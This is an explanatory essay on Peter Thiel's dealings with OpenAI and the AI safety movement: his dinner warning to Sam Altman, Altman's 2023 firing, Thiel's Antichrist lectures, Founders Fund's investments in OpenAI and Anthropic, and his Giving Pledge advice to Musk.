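Thiel and Altman had dinner in Los Angeles shortly before OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in November 2023. According to The Decoder's *Peter Thiel reportedly warned Sam Altman about AI safety conflicts*, Thiel warned Altman about the influence of effective altruism inside the company. He said Yudkowsky, whose institute Thiel had once funded, had "programmed half the people in your company to believe in that stuff", presumably meaning the idea that advanced AI could wipe out humanity. Altman dismissed the prospect of a takeover by "AI safety people" and pointed to Musk's departure in 2018. He seems to have meant that OpenAI had already continued without the member most famous for worrying about AI.

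The story comes from a 2025 Wall Street Journal article by Keach Hagey, a reporter at the paper, published ahead of her biography of Altman, *The Optimist*. Al-Sibai reports in *This Appears to Be Why Sam Altman Actually Got Fired by OpenAI* that the article drew on dozens of interviews with insiders. Transformer's *Book Review* says Karen Hao's *Empire of AI* corroborates virtually everything in Hagey's book. That is a good reason to trust Hagey's reporting in general, but it isn't a second source for the dinner. Whoever repeated Thiel's words to her also may not have remembered them exactly.

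Thiel's warning soon seemed to come true. On 16 November four of OpenAI's six directors, including the AI safety researcher Helen Toner, voted to fire Altman. He returned within days, after much of the staff threatened to leave.

People who shared the safety concerns disputed Thiel's explanation. Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi), a blogger who thinks future AI might kill everyone, called Thiel's story "false and paranoid" in *OpenAI #12*. He did not doubt that Thiel told it and thought Thiel probably believed it, but he argued that the board fired Altman for dishonesty. His main example was that Altman had told Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist and a director, that another director wanted Toner off the board. The other director had said no such thing. Altman had also failed to tell the board that he owned OpenAI's startup investment fund. Toner has also complained that the board was not kept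 informed. *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired* (Hetzner, 2024) quotes her as saying that "we learned about ChatGPT on Twitter".

The evidence mostly favors Mowshowitz. Sutskever and Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, had spent months collecting examples of Altman's conduct, so the case against him was well advanced before Thiel's dinner. Safety was part of that case, since one complaint was that Altman had misled Murati about whether a new model needed a safety review. But if Yudkowsky had converted half the company, many employees should have been glad to see Altman go. Sutskever expected them to be, and was surprised when they supported Altman.

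### From AI risk to the Antichrist

By February 2024, Thiel had turned against the AI safety movement, but he still thought AI could be dangerous. That month he told the economist Tyler Cowen, in Conversations with Tyler's *Political Theology* (2024), that apocalyptic fears about AI "deserve to be taken seriously". He wanted to add "a one-world totalitarian government" to the usual list of threats to humanity, and found it "at least as scary as the others".

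Thiel worried that fear of the other threats would bring about such a government. His example was a 2019 essay by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. In Thiel's rather loose summary, Bostrom's way of stopping AI risks would require an effective world government, effective policing and global control of computing power. Thiel said that sounded "at least as scary as the AI". He also suggested that effective altruists were in practice doing what the Chinese Communist Party wanted, because they were trying to stop large language models, a technology in which the United States was probably ahead. He called this an "intuition" and gave no evidence for it.

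Thiel has also been pessimistic about the companies building AI, and much of what he says resembles Yudkowsky's views. *Thiel on AI & Racing with China* includes his reply to a hopeful story about people creating a new intelligent species, which he called "the Silicon Valley propaganda story" and gave a 1% chance of working out. He expected that even if one company behaved ethically, another would make the same promises and cut corners.

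Thiel's religious language grew stronger over the next two years. In Christian tradition, the Antichrist is a deceiver who takes Christ's place before the end of the world, and Thiel thinks it could be a political system as well as a person. In an October 2024 interview with the Hoover Institution, he again treated AI as potentially apocalyptic. He has also said the Antichrist would probably present itself as "a great humanitarian" and "an effective altruist".

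In September and October 2025 he gave four private lectures on the subject in San Francisco. They were off the record, but The Nerd Reich's *Peter Thiel says Antichrist 'Wants a Nobel Peace Prize.'* reports that Reuters, The Guardian and The Washington Post all obtained transcripts. According to Gizmodo, Thiel said in the first lecture, on 15 September, that the Antichrist would have been an evil scientist like Dr. Strangelove in the 17th or 18th century, but in the 21st is "a Luddite who wants to stop all science". His examples were "someone like Greta or Eliezer", meaning the climate activist Greta Thunberg and Yudkowsky.

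Thiel calls such people "legionnaires" of the Antichrist, though Fortune (2026) explains that in his telling they are not consciously aligned with anything sinister. He took the lectures to Rome in March 2026 and has since returned to the theme in an essay. The essay draws on a story by the Russian philosopher Vladimir Solovyov, in which a charming Antichrist wins people over by promising peace.

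Most of Thiel's argument does not depend on the theology. He argues that frightened people will trade much of their freedom for safety. A halt to AI would work only if it applied everywhere, which would require an authority able to watch and police the whole world. If that authority became a tyranny, nobody could escape it by moving abroad. Thiel also sees AI as almost the only technology still advancing, and he thinks a society without growth will turn to fighting over what it has. He concludes that people who campaign to stop AI are helping to bring about a dictatorship, whatever they intend.

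This is a reasonable worry about a worldwide ban. It is much less convincing as an objection to ordinary regulation, such as compulsory safety tests, which a single country can impose and later repeal.

The main objection is that Thiel has no good way to tell a would-be tyrant from someone giving an accurate warning, since both will talk about danger and ask for rules. Arc Magazine concluded more bluntly from the lectures that "the Antichrist is anyone who opposes people like Peter Thiel". Thiel also warns audiences about a looming catastrophe, so his own test could be applied to him. Deciding whether Yudkowsky is a false prophet requires knowing how dangerous AI is, and the idea of the Antichrist doesn't help determine that.

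Thiel thinks AI matters less than many people believe. In a 2025 interview with Ross Douthat of The New York Times, he called it "more than a nothing burger" but less than a total transformation of society, and compared it to the internet in the late 1990s. If he is right, stopping AI would give up a lot for a modest gain in safety. If AI turns out to be far more powerful than the internet, continuing to develop it is also riskier. He had also told Cowen that he was uneasy about the advantage AI gives to the largest companies, and wondered whether it was a centralizing technology. If so, leaving AI alone could also put too much power in a few hands.

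Thiel's reading of the Bible is also open to dispute. He likes to cite 1 Thessalonians 5:3, and calls its phrase "peace and safety" the slogan of the Antichrist. Commentators usually take the verse to describe people who feel secure just before disaster strikes, a description that fits poorly with researchers who keep predicting disaster. Newser's *Peter Thiel Has Thoughts on the Antichrist* quotes a brief reply from Yudkowsky, who said he understood that authorities from several denominations had found Thiel's view incompatible with conventional Christian belief.

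### Founders Fund's shares in AI companies

Thiel's venture firm, Founders Fund, has bought shares in OpenAI at least twice. In January 2023, Fortune (2023), citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that Founders Fund and Thrive Capital were in talks to buy $300 million of OpenAI stock. The Information, a technology news site, later reported that Founders Fund had agreed to buy that month. Its share of the $300 million is unclear, because ForkLog's *OpenAI Concludes Share Sale Valued at $86 Billion* cites an April 2023 report that names three more buyers.

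Founders Fund bought no shares when employees and investors sold more at the end of 2023, at nearly three times the earlier valuation, and The Information described the firm as largely avoiding generative AI. It invested again in August 2025, when OpenAI raised $8.3 billion. Smith (2025), in *OpenAI's latest funding round was so popular early investors were reportedly miffed*, lists the firm among the participants but does not say how much it invested.

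| Date | Company | What Founders Fund did | Company valuation |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2023 | OpenAI | Agreed to buy existing shares | $29 billion |
| Late 2023 | OpenAI | Declined to buy more | $86 billion |
| August 2025 | OpenAI | Joined an $8.3 billion round | $300 billion |
| February 2026 | Anthropic | Co-led a $30 billion round | $380 billion |

The Anthropic investment is the surprising one, because seven OpenAI employees left to found that company in 2021, largely over the safety concerns that Thiel complained about at dinner. Anthropic (2026) named Founders Fund as one of five co-leaders of its funding round, five months after Thiel's first San Francisco lecture. He could probably have stopped the deal, since in 2025 he was one of Founders Fund's three directors, each of whom can veto any investment above $10 million. The simplest explanation is that he and his partners expected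 to make money. He had previously kept his investments separate from his opinions with MIRI and DeepMind.

None of these purchases counts toward the founding pledge. Founders Fund invests other people's money as well as Thiel's, and it bought shares in OpenAI's for-profit business. In 2023 it bought them from existing shareholders, so the money went to them and not to OpenAI. The 2025 round brought OpenAI new money, but in exchange for a stake.

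An investor in OpenAI could have done much better financially than a donor. If Founders Fund bought $1 million of shares at the $29 billion valuation, they would have been worth up to about $10 million at the $300 billion valuation of August 2025. That same month, Clark (2025), in *OpenAI staffers to sell $6 billion in stock to SoftBank, other investors*, reported a planned sale at a $500 billion valuation, at which the shares would be worth up to about $17 million. The true gains would be smaller because OpenAI issued new shares in the meantime, diluting the old ones. If Thiel gave the nonprofit $1 million in 2016, he got at most a tax deduction.

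The sums are also much larger. Founders Fund's partners indicated in September 2025 that their newest growth fund would invest about $460 million in each of ten companies. One such investment would be more than three times the total that donors gave the OpenAI nonprofit from 2016 to 2021.

A donation gave Thiel no right to buy OpenAI shares, and nothing public suggests that OpenAI rewarded him for one. His early support might still have helped his firm a little in the August 2025 round. Investors wanted five times as many shares as OpenAI was offering, and some existing backers were annoyed at how few they got, so a friendship with Altman could have been useful.

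### His advice on the Giving Pledge

Thiel has spoken more openly about another philanthropic promise, the Giving Pledge. Bill Gates, Melinda French Gates and Warren Buffett launched it in 2010 to ask very rich people to commit at least half their wealth to charity, during their lives or in their wills. Musk reportedly signed it in 2012. In lecture material that Reuters obtained, Thiel recalled urging Musk to withdraw. Coacci (2025), in *Peter Thiel says he warned Elon Musk to ditch donating*, quotes him explaining that the money would go "to left-wing nonprofits that will be chosen by Bill Gates".

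Thiel also told Musk that, given the chance of Musk dying in the coming year, keeping the promise was equivalent to handing Gates $1.4 billion. This is an expected value, the probability of death multiplied by the amount that would then go to charity. Coacci puts Musk's fortune at $473 billion, and half of that is about $237 billion, so the figure would imply a chance of death of roughly 0.6%, though Thiel may have started from a different estimate of Musk's wealth. Musk asked whether he was supposed to leave the money to his children instead. Thiel replied that giving it to Gates would be "much worse". Only Thiel's side of this conversation is public.

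The Giving Pledge is a moral commitment, not a contract, and many signers have not kept it. Coacci cites a 2025 Institute for Policy Studies report which found that only eight of the 22 American signers who had died had met their pledge. Thiel evidently saw nothing wrong with abandoning such a promise if the money would go to people whose politics he disliked.

Thiel was talking about someone else's promise, years after OpenAI's launch, so his advice is only weak evidence of how he treated his own pledge. But it would be consistent with him letting his support for OpenAI lapse once he lost patience with the AI safety movement.
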